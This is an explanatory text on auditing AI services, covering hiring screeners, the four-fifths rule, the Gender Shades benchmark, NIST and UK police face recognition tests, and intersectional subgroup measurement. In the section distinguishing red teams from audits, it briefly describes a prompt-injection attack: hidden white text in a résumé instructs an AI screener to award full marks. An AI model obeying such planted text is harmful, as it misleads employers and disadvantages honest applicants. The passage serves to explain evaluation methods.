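# Auditing Commercial and Public-Sector AI Services: Test Sets, Intersectional Evaluation, Incident Reports and Repairs

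## What an algorithmic audit is and how its basic numbers work

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of an AI service against a stated standard, ending in reported findings. The service is already in use or about to be, such as a program that ranks job applicants, flags welfare claims or selects patients for extra care. Company staff, hired firms, academics, journalists and regulators all run audits, largely because a developer's headline figure, usually a single accuracy score, can be correct without showing that the service works badly for some people.

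### What makes a test an audit

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many US workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Suppose a retail chain buys a program that scores résumés from 0 to 100, and the chain's recruiters read only those that score above 60.

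An audit of this screener has five parts: a deployed service, a standard, evidence, a finding and an addressee. The service is the vendor's model together with the chain's cut-off of 60 and the résumés the chain actually receives. The auditor sets the standard beforehand, for instance that women should pass at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men. The evidence might be last year's applications or a batch of invented résumés. The finding is a verdict on whether the service meets the standard, and the addressee is somebody who can act on that verdict, such as the chain's head of personnel, the vendor, a regulator or the public. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, emphasize the standard most, defining auditing as systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic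 Systems*, also require the criteria to be concrete enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence.

People often call several related activities audits too. In a developer's evaluation, the vendor building the screener tests each version on résumés it has set aside, to learn whether it beats the previous one. The vendor chooses the measure and doesn't have to share the result outside the company. A red team attacks the system, for example by hiding white text in a résumé that instructs the screener to award full marks. One success is worth reporting, although the chain learns little from it about how ordinary applicants fare.

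In an impact assessment, the chain works out whom the screener could harm and how, usually before switching it on. Canada's federal government requires one for its own automated decision systems. The assessment is a questionnaire, which Cen and Alur describe as having 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. An official could in principle fill in much of it before the system had processed any cases. A certification labels the screener as meeting a published standard, and it may be based on an audit.

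Researchers disagree about where to draw these lines. Cen and Alur classify the impact assessments required by European data-protection law as internal audits. Lam and colleagues separate the two, because an audit must end in an outcome such as pass or fail, while an assessment typically ends in an open-ended list of risks. Their distinction is more useful, because a system cannot fail an assessment that only lists risks.

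Audits also differ in who does the testing. In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff do it. In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires an outsider, normally under a contract that sets the scope. In an external audit, the tester is an outsider whom the organisation neither hires nor controls, such as a newspaper, a university group or a regulator. Some sources use these terms differently. Cen and Alur call the hired auditor "external" and the unhired one "third-party", while Lam and colleagues count a contractor without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest as internal.

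Lam and colleagues also doubt that an outsider's test without adequate access to the system is an audit in the conventional sense. All six list an affiliation with BABL AI, a firm that performs audits, and their stricter definition fits that kind of work. They are right that an outsider who sees only a screener's outputs can misjudge what produced them. But their definition would exclude most of the tests that gave the field its name.

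### From paired applicants to online services

The audit method comes from the study of discrimination, and only loosely from accounting. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the first audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In such a study, researchers present a landlord with two applicants who match in everything relevant except race, then compare the landlord's answers.

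Testers who apply in person can detect face-to-face discrimination, but no two people differ in race alone. One may be more charming, and a tester who expects to be rejected may help cause the rejection. Tests by letter avoid much of this. A researcher writes résumés with equal education and experience, puts "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others at random, and sends them to real employers. If the "Emily" résumés get more replies than chance would explain, the name is the likely cause. These tests waste the time of innocent employers. They also work only if the employers don't know about them, so researchers have to forgo the usual informed consent. Sandvig and colleagues think that only questions of great public importance justify this.

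Meanwhile, discrimination had also appeared in computer systems. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to look up flights from many airlines. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the ranking to favour American's flights. Travel agents and rival airlines then noticed that the top result was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. American's president told Congress that this preferential display was the reason the airline had built the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

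Sandvig and colleagues did not expect that kind of disclosure to help much in auditing modern platforms, even if a regulator could compel it. No company's code contains a line telling the program to discriminate if the applicant is not white. A harmful pattern may arise only when the code runs on particular data, so the investigator has to submit cases and examine the results, as the housing testers did. Sandvig and colleagues outlined five audit designs, from reading the code to recruiting crowds of paid users as testers, and favoured the last, partly because American computer-crime law made automated testing risky.

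When audits moved online, they began to focus on individual companies. A housing study in the 1970s sampled many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, and no single landlord mattered much. Online, a single company may be nearly the whole market (Google's share of search reached 98% in some countries), so the auditor ends up investigating that company, which will probably fight back. One early case that Sandvig and colleagues cite is Benjamin Edelman's 2010 work on Google's search results, which found what looked like hard-coded rules placing Google's own health service first for health queries. Google had publicly said it used no such rules, and it stopped the practice after some publicity. Online services are also harder to examine than landlords. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a later overview that Sandvig co-wrote, stresses how quickly the material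 that algorithms select changes and disappears.

Audit studies were meant for courtrooms, so their designers kept the statistics simple enough for a judge to follow, often just a comparison of percentages. The core measures of an algorithmic audit are still this simple.

### Errors and selections

In this invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply to the retail chain. The screener selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Half of each group could do the job, and somebody knows which applicants those are.

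| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Qualified and selected | 42 | 32 | 74 |
| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Error rate | 16% | 26% | 21% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 36% | 26% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. The error rate is the share of all cases that the screener gets wrong, in either direction. Auditors separate false positives from false negatives because they harm different people. A false positive here is an unqualified applicant whom the screener selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it selects (8 of 50 in both groups). A false negative is a qualified applicant whom it rejects, and the false negative rate is the share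 of qualified applicants it rejects (8 of 50 for men and 18 of 50 for women). This rate accounts for the whole difference between men and women in this example, where a qualified woman is more than twice as likely as a qualified man to be rejected.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so for women it is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Calculating it doesn't require knowing who was qualified, which makes it easy to compute but limits what anyone can conclude from it. If 50 of the men and only 40 of the women had been qualified, a screener that made no mistakes would have produced the same 0.8. The chain could also raise the ratio to 1.0 by admitting ten more unqualified women, but the screener would still reject 36% of the qualified women.

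Statistical parity means equal selection rates across groups, and equalized odds means equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, treats them as the field's founding definitions. An auditor would usually want both sets of figures. In hiring, though, the chain rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, so any false negative rate depends on a stand-in for "qualified" that may itself be skewed. This is probably a large part of why audits of hiring tools rely mainly on selection rates.

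### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set a threshold for the impact ratio. Under the text still in the EEOC's regulations (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not when the ratio is greater. The retail chain's ratio is exactly 0.8, so neither clause covers it. If one fewer woman had been selected, the ratio would be 0.78, below the threshold.

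Under the Guidelines, a gap that breaches the four-fifths threshold may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. With 50 men and 39 women selected, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 12% of the time even if the screener treated men and women alike, which most statisticians would not call significant. A smaller gap can count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. If a national employer's screener selected 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold, but a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Ferrara argues more generally that fixed thresholds raise false alarms over small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

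The ratio can also be misleading when nearly everyone passes. If a screener accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is about 0.92, well above the threshold, even though the screener rejects women at five times the rate of men.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and was never the legal test. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion of 9 June, sets out the steps of a claim under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that deals with employment. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative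 with less impact. An impact ratio is relevant to the first step but cannot prove it alone, because the ratio does not identify the cause.

The same opinion declares the EEOC's Guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that holding employers liable for unequal results, regardless of likely intent, pushes them to make decisions by race to keep those results equal. On this view, a disparity matters only as evidence that somebody probably meant to discriminate. Burrows starts instead with the qualified applicant whom a system rejects for reasons even the employer can't explain. For her, the legal question is whether the screen measures what the job requires. The disagreement matters especially for AI tools, because a model trained on unrepresentative data can produce a large gap that nobody intended.

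The rule's official standing is uncertain for now. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. But the EEOC has moved to withdraw the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not change other agencies' use of the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how some employers may now hesitate to test their tools for unintended bias at all. The arithmetic will remain in use even if the Guidelines are withdrawn, if only because New York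 City's audit law for hiring tools relies on the same ratio.

### What one average leaves out

None of these measures shows differences between groups if the auditor computes it only once, over everybody. Suppose the vendor tests the screener on 10,000 résumés, 500 of them from applicants with foreign degrees, and the screener gets 30% of those 500 wrong. Those 150 mistakes add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. If the screener errs on 4% of the other 9,500 résumés, it makes 530 mistakes in total. The vendor can then truthfully advertise an accuracy of 94.7%, even though the error rate for applicants with foreign degrees is 30%.

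This can happen, and persist, even when the vendor's team is careful. The engineers might have time for only one improvement before the next release. Cutting the error rate for foreign degrees from 30% to 15% would remove 75 mistakes, while cutting the rate for everyone else from 4% to 3% would remove 95. A team judged on the overall average will sensibly choose the second, and the published accuracy will rise while the small group's error rate stays the same.

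Auditors find disparities by disaggregating, which means computing the same error rate separately for each group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this for commercial face-analysis services in their 2018 audit *Gender Shades*. The calculation is simple if the test set includes enough people from each group and records each person's group, but many test sets do neither.

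## How the make-up of a test set changes the result

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru audited three commercial services that label a photographed face as female or male. To compare groups, they needed many photographs of darker-skinned women, but the standard collections contained very few.

### Why the existing photographs were unsuitable

An earlier study estimated that the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, were 77.5% male and 83.5% white. The developers of one face recognition system reported 97.35% accuracy on this collection, with no breakdown by race or gender. Such collections were unbalanced partly because researchers usually gathered pictures in bulk and used a face detector to pick out the ones with faces, so the kinds of faces the detector tended to miss were often left out.

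Lighter-skinned people made up most of two newer sets, 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released IJB-A in 2015, with photographs of 500 public figures. Its makers had aimed for geographical variety and did not use a face detector. Adience, a 2014 set for testing gender and age classification, covers 2,284 people. One of the two authors gave a skin type to one photograph of each person, leaving out 90 people in Adience whose pictures were too unclear. Only 22 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a service could have got all of them wrong and still scored 95.6%.

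(One figure caption in the paper gives 4.4% as the share of darker women in Adience. The figure's own data give 7.4%, and that agrees with the paper's totals. The 4.4% belongs to IJB-A.)

### The 1,270 parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits on government websites. Politicians are public figures whose names are known, and the licences allowed reuse. They wanted parliaments with many women, in countries at opposite ends of the range of skin types. They used an international ranking of parliaments by gender parity to choose Senegal, South Africa and Rwanda, whose parliament had the highest share of women in the world, along with the Nordic countries Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The set contained 1,270 people, of whom 21.3% were darker women, 25.0% darker men, 23.3% lighter women and 30.3% lighter men.

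"Gender Shades" sorted people by skin type rather than race. People whom Americans call Black have many different skin tones, so a test set could include many Black people and still contain few faces with dark skin. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time, so no single list would have fitted all six parliaments in the test set. Skin type also affects how well people photograph, because default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better.

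The skin-type labels came from the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three people, including both authors, labelled every portrait for gender and skin type, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist then decided the final skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. A clinic would use a questionnaire and an instrument that measures colour, whereas an estimate from a photograph can easily be off by one type. With only two groups, such an error matters only at the boundary between III and IV, and the authors chose countries far apart partly to keep that boundary clear.

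### The errors of the three services

The tests took place in April and May 2017. The study included Microsoft and IBM because both held large shares of the market. Earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each tended to do better on their own populations, so the study also included Face++, from a company based in China, to see whether the same held for gender classification. The test set had no Asian parliament, so the study could examine only half of that question. None of the three companies' documentation reported accuracy on an existing gender benchmark.

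| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

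Microsoft's 20.8% error rate appears to be the share of darker women whom the service labelled male. That reading agrees with the paper's prose, and the published figures add up under it. They don't add up under the paper's stated definition of the error rate, one minus the positive predictive value, which would make 20.8% the share of darker faces labelled "female" that belonged to men.

The gap in error rates between darker and lighter people did not shrink sharply among the South African portraits, as it should have if picture quality had caused it. European portraits tended to have higher resolution and steadier poses than African ones, so poor pictures, rather than skin colour, might have explained most of the gap. But the South African portraits were comparable to the European ones in resolution, had the most consistent pose and lighting of any country's, and included both lighter people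 (91) and darker people (346). Microsoft misclassified 23.8% of the darker South African women, IBM 33.1% and Face++ 36.0%, while no service misclassified more than 1.6% of the lighter women or lighter men there.

The same check gives a different result for darker men. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on the roughly 190 darker South African men, so all of its roughly 19 errors on darker men must have been among the other 126, an error rate of about 15%. Nearly all of those 126 were Senegalese or Rwandan. Portraits from Senegal and Rwanda varied more in pose and lighting, and the Senegalese had the darkest skin on average, so either could be the reason. Picture quality may account for a good part of the errors on men, although it is a poor explanation for the errors on women.

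Skin colour itself may not have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the services' training data.

### The same errors under a different average

An overall error rate is an average of the subgroup error rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the test set. For Microsoft's service on the parliamentarians, the sum is

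0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% = 6.3%.

IJB-A has a different mix, with 4.4% darker women, 16.0% darker men, 20.2% lighter women and 59.4% lighter men. With the same four error rates, the sum becomes

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% = 2.2%.

The error rate falls by almost two-thirds although the software is the same. It would be about 2.7% with Adience's mix. IBM's error rate would fall from 12.1% to about 5.1% with the IJB-A mix.

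This calculation assumes that subgroup error rates stay the same across different sets of photographs, which is doubtful, since IJB-A and Adience contain far more varied pictures than official portraits. The South African parliamentarians give some idea of the possible discrepancy. Applying Microsoft's four error rates to the mix of subgroups there predicts an overall error of 10.1%, but the actual figure was 8.4%. The 2.2% figure therefore illustrates how the weights affect overall error and is not an estimate of what Microsoft would have scored on IJB-A.

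The make-up of a test set can also change which product looks best. On the full set, Microsoft's service made the fewest errors. On a set of only darker-skinned men, Face++ would have had the lowest error rate, at 0.7%, against 6.0% and 12.0% for the other two services. A buyer who relied on that test would have picked a service that misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

A balanced set does not solve this, because its average also depends on a choice of weights. Hardly any customer serves a population split into four nearly equal parts, so few would see the 6.3% average in practice. The subgroup rates are more useful, since a customer who knows the make-up of its own users can reweight them to match.

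### Objections to the benchmark

Buolamwini and Gebru raised several of the usual criticisms themselves, calling the labels "female" and "male" reductionist and noting that they leave out transgender identities. The companies never explained whether their services were meant to detect sex or gender identity. The researchers used the two labels because the services did, and judged each parliamentarian's gender from name, title and appearance. This is a reasonable way to test whether a product does what its maker says it does, but it can't show how the services treat people whom neither label fits, or settle whether anyone should sell such a product.

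The Fitzpatrick scale is skewed towards light skin. Three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white, which leaves only three for everyone else. Splitting the scale into two groups makes it coarser still, so a single figure for "darker women" may hide large differences among them. Coarse labels are unlikely to have caused the gap between the two groups, though, because random labelling errors would have made the groups more alike and the measured difference too small.

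Official portraits show cooperative people who face the camera in decent light. The researchers deliberately chose such portraits as an optimistic sample and expected error rates to be higher on everyday photographs. That seems likely, though they did not measure it. The gap between groups would not necessarily grow by the same amount.

The services also returned a label based on a cut-off that the vendor set and users could not change. IBM added a confidence score, which stayed near 1 for lighter faces and ranged from roughly 0.75 to 1 for darker women. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker women and 0.7% of darker men, which suggests that its cut-off favoured "male" for darker faces. Another cut-off might have spread the errors more evenly between the sexes, but it might not have lowered the overall error rate for darker people, which was 16.5%, against 4.7% for lighter people. Because customers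 had to use the vendor's cut-off, the published error rates describe the service as it was sold.

### From gender labels to face recognition

A different complaint, from the NIST report *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), is that critics often cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested. A gender classifier assigns a single photograph one label from a fixed list. A face recognition system converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system treats them as photographs of the same person. Poor performance at gender classification therefore does not establish poor performance at face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru had called for separate tests of recognition, although their introduction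 used police face recognition to explain why the subject mattered.

NIST's much larger test ran 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. The photographs came from US police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other photographs the researchers used country of birth instead, and only for 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

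In face recognition, a false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. False positives can lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was held for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

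Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, so the pattern is probably related to where developers get their training photographs. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than the middle-aged. The results differed a lot between products, and the researchers could not detect any difference in false positives for some very accurate search algorithms. The objection about tasks was therefore correct, but most of the face recognition algorithms also had group differences.

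False negative rates varied much less, usually by a factor below 3, and the group that fared worst depended on the photographs. In the mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment, the algorithms failed to match Asian and American Indian people more often than white or African American people. In the hurried border photographs, they generally did worst on people born in Africa and the Caribbean, so an auditor who tested only one collection would have been wrong about which group fared worst in the other.

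NIST now publishes rolling results. The table of false matches on NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated on 5 March 2025, covers 50 groups, split by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison pairs two different people from the same group. This makes the test demanding, because random pairs would include many that no system confuses, such as a young man and an elderly woman. Each algorithm has one fixed threshold, set so that it wrongly matches 3 pairs in 100,000 overall.

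According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page from a company that sells face comparison software, the Federation of American Scientists reports that the top-performing system as of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The practical importance of this ratio depends on the base rate. If the rate for the men were one in a million, the rate for the women would be about one in 2,800, which would seldom matter for unlocking a phone. It could matter a great deal in a search through millions of police photographs, because the system would make so many comparisons.

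### What the threshold does in a police search

British police use such a search to identify suspects from CCTV, doorbell cameras and phones. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month of roughly 19 million custody photographs. Each search returns a list of possible matches, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check. CaraComp, citing the police inspectorate, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match.

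The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software behind this search, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from acting and extras agencies and some of them police cadets. To imitate a police database, it added about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and white people and between women and men.

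In 3,513 searches the volunteer's photograph was in the database, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any match above the threshold was a false positive. The columns for women and men below give the share of those searches that returned a false positive.

| Threshold | Right person found | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
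|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black women had false positives almost 100 times as often as white women. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but the gap between their false positive rates grows from roughly 10 percentage points to 57. A vendor could therefore reassure readers by quoting the ratio at 0.70, even though far more innocent people would be on the lists at that threshold. A reporter who wanted to alarm them could quote the ratio at 0.80, which is imprecise because it is based on very few errors for white women.

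A threshold of 0.90 removes the false positives, but the share of searches that found the right person differed by race. It was 97.9% for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. A missed match usually does the person in the photograph no harm, though it may matter to the victim of a crime. A false positive harms someone in the database who resembles the suspect and may have had nothing to do with the event.

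The authorities would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*), so it is hard to say which row of the table applies to real searches. The Home Office states that, at the setting police use, the search returns a true match more than 99% of the time when one exists. In the laboratory's figures, this happens only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups are large.

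Wilding and Boffey also describe an attempt to fix the problem. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and their national council ordered a higher threshold, which substantially reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained about losing investigative leads. According to internal documents, the share of searches producing a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

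We can't tell from that drop how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. If police made a similar change, either many of the lost leads pointed to the wrong person, or real crime-scene photographs score so much lower than the volunteers' photographs that a strict threshold discards correct matches too. Both are probably true to some extent, and a test on real search images could have shown how much each contributed.

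The laboratory also calculated how the results would change with a different mix of people in the search photographs. In the balanced test at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrongly suggested top candidates and white men 4%. When the researchers reweighted the searches to match the people whom police arrest, Black women fell to 9% and white men rose to 29%. The report remarks that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias, which is true of the totals, but the reweighted totals also make the remaining bias harder to see. In the arrest figures the report uses, Black women are only 1% of the people arrested and white men are 69%, so even after reweighting, Black women appear among the false candidates at about nine times their share of searches, and white men at less than half of theirs.

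The government has since bought replacement software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the new software made no mistakes on the same photographs at any threshold between 3052 and 3981, because the highest score for two different people was 3051 and the lowest for two pictures of the same person was 3981. Each vendor has its own scale, so these numbers can't be compared with Cognitec's. Differences reappear outside the error-free range. At a threshold of 2010, for example, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the laboratory did not find the variation by ethnicity and sex statistically significant.

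A perfect score reflects well on the software, but it also means that the test has become too easy to reveal any remaining gap. The photographers had retaken pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes, while police work with worse images. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account of a November 2026 inspection, says that some users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The photographs in the database can be poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that official reviewers in Scotland judged a "sizeable portion" of custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition.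 Since blur and bad lighting change the scores, a threshold of 3500 that works perfectly on good portraits may not work on a still from a doorbell camera.

### What a benchmark should state

A reader first needs to know which people the test is supposed to represent and which it leaves out. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark contains no children. The National Physical Laboratory's 401 volunteers included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, but the report gives no separate results for them.

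An audit should explain who assigned its labels and how. Buolamwini and Gebru relied on a dermatologist's assessment of photographs, the National Physical Laboratory on volunteers' own reports of their ethnicity, and NIST mostly on country of birth. A result for "darker" faces under one labelling system cannot be treated as a result for "Black" people under another, although news reports often do so.

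Sampling covers how the people and pictures got into the set and how the testers handled awkward cases. In the test of Cognitec's software, the staff rechecked 28 photographs that had given odd results and marked the position of the eyes by hand. The choice was defensible because police can do this too, but the results show how the software performs with a careful operator rather than a hurried one. The rate for a small subgroup also needs a margin of error, since a rate based on 60 Black women can differ noticeably from the true rate by chance.

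An audit should define its task specifically enough that nobody mistakes a test of gender labels for a test of identification. Within face recognition, it also matters whether the system returns every face above a threshold or always returns a fixed number of the closest faces, such as 50. In the second case, a search for anyone who isn't in the database returns 50 wrong candidates. Grother and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on how well the human reviewer rejects those candidates, and no longer on group differences in the software's false positive rate.

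The benchmark should give false positive and false negative rates for each group at one fixed threshold, preferably the one in use. Many academic studies instead adjust the threshold until the false positive rate reaches a chosen level, then compare only the false negatives. Grother and colleagues object that this hides differences in false positives, because almost every working system applies the same threshold to everyone.

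Finally, a benchmark result holds for a particular version, threshold and kind of photograph, and the operator should repeat the test when any of these changes. After *Gender Shades*, the three companies released versions with lower error rates, so the 2017 figures are out of date. But operators may keep using an old version after a better one is released. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that by 2025 Cognitec had reached version 5.9 and had improved markedly in NIST's tests. The police were still running 5.5, so the bad results still applied to them.

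## Measuring groups defined by two or more traits at once

A service can treat women and men about equally, and Black and white people about equally, and still treat Black women worse than everyone else. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described this problem in US discrimination law in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) and named it intersectionality. Auditors of algorithms later adopted the idea and now use "intersectional subgroup" for any set of people who share two or more traits.

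### The layoffs at General Motors

One of Crenshaw's main examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis assembly plant. Until May 1970 the company kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours. Some white women worked in the department that made seats and upholstery, but no Black women did. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, and by late 1973 it employed 155. In January 1974 the company cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, starting with the newest employees. About three-quarters of all workers kept their jobs, but the janitor was the only Black woman who did. These figures come from the Eighth Circuit's 1977 appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*.

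The trial court had refused in 1976 to consider a claim specific to Black women, saying it would examine race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both." The sex claim failed partly because General Motors had employed women for years, although those women were white. The court thought the race claim viable but wanted the plaintiffs to join a separate race discrimination suit against the company. When the judge in that suit refused to merge the two, the court dismissed the race claim. The dismissal therefore did not rest on figures showing that the company had treated Black workers equally, and the plaintiffs had nowhere to present the comparison that mattered to them.

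The court also worried that combining traits would create endless new protected classes. Crenshaw replied in a footnote that white men who claim reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, and that no court seemed to have rejected their claims for that reason.

On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning. It still upheld the dismissal of the sex claim because the Supreme Court had just decided that a neutral seniority system can be lawful even if it perpetuates earlier discrimination. It sent another part of the case back. By 1980, another appeals court had held that Title VII does protect Black women.

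In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a second case in Crenshaw's article, Black women held between 0% and 2.2% of the company's first-level supervisory jobs. The court would not let the plaintiff, a Black woman, represent all women, so she couldn't rely on the much larger disparity between women and men. It then found that promoting just two Black women would have produced the expected number, and that the shortfall was too small to establish a case. Small numbers cause the same difficulty in most intersectional audits, because the more precisely an auditor describes a group, the fewer people remain to count.

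Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from one or more directions can cause an accident. A Black woman may face the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, or both. She may also face discrimination that is specific to Black women and that we could not predict by adding the other two together.

### Equal on each trait, unequal on the combination

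Two invented résumé screeners show how these possibilities appear in audit figures. Each screener receives 100 applications from each of four groups.

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Black women selected | 40% | 40% |
| Black men selected | 60% | 50% |
| White women selected | 60% | 50% |
| White men selected | 40% | 60% |
| Impact ratio by sex | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Impact ratio by race | 1.0 | 0.82 |
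| Lowest subgroup ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Screener A selects 100 of the 200 women and 100 of the 200 men, with the same totals by race, so an audit of single traits would find no gap. Yet it selects Black women at two-thirds of the rate for white women. Screener B has gaps by sex and by race, each small enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Its lowest subgroup ratio is also 0.67, because both gaps lower the selection rate for Black women.

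An auditor who crosses traits may want to know which subgroup fares worst, how large the gap is, or whether the combination has an effect beyond the two separate ones. The usual way to calculate that last effect is to take the difference between Black women and Black men and subtract the difference between white women and white men. For Screener B this gives (40 − 50) − (50 − 60) = 0, so the two disadvantages simply add up. For Screener A it gives (40 − 60) − (60 − 40) = −40 percentage points, a large effect that comes only from the combination. But Screener A treats white men just as badly as Black women, which adding up the usual disadvantages would not predict.

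The result can also depend on whether the auditor adds or multiplies the effects of the separate traits. In Screener B, white women and Black men each have five-sixths of the white men's selection rate. Multiplying the white men's rate by five-sixths twice predicts about 41.7% for Black women, slightly more than the actual 40%, so there is a small combined effect on a ratio scale. An audit that reports such an effect should state which scale it used.

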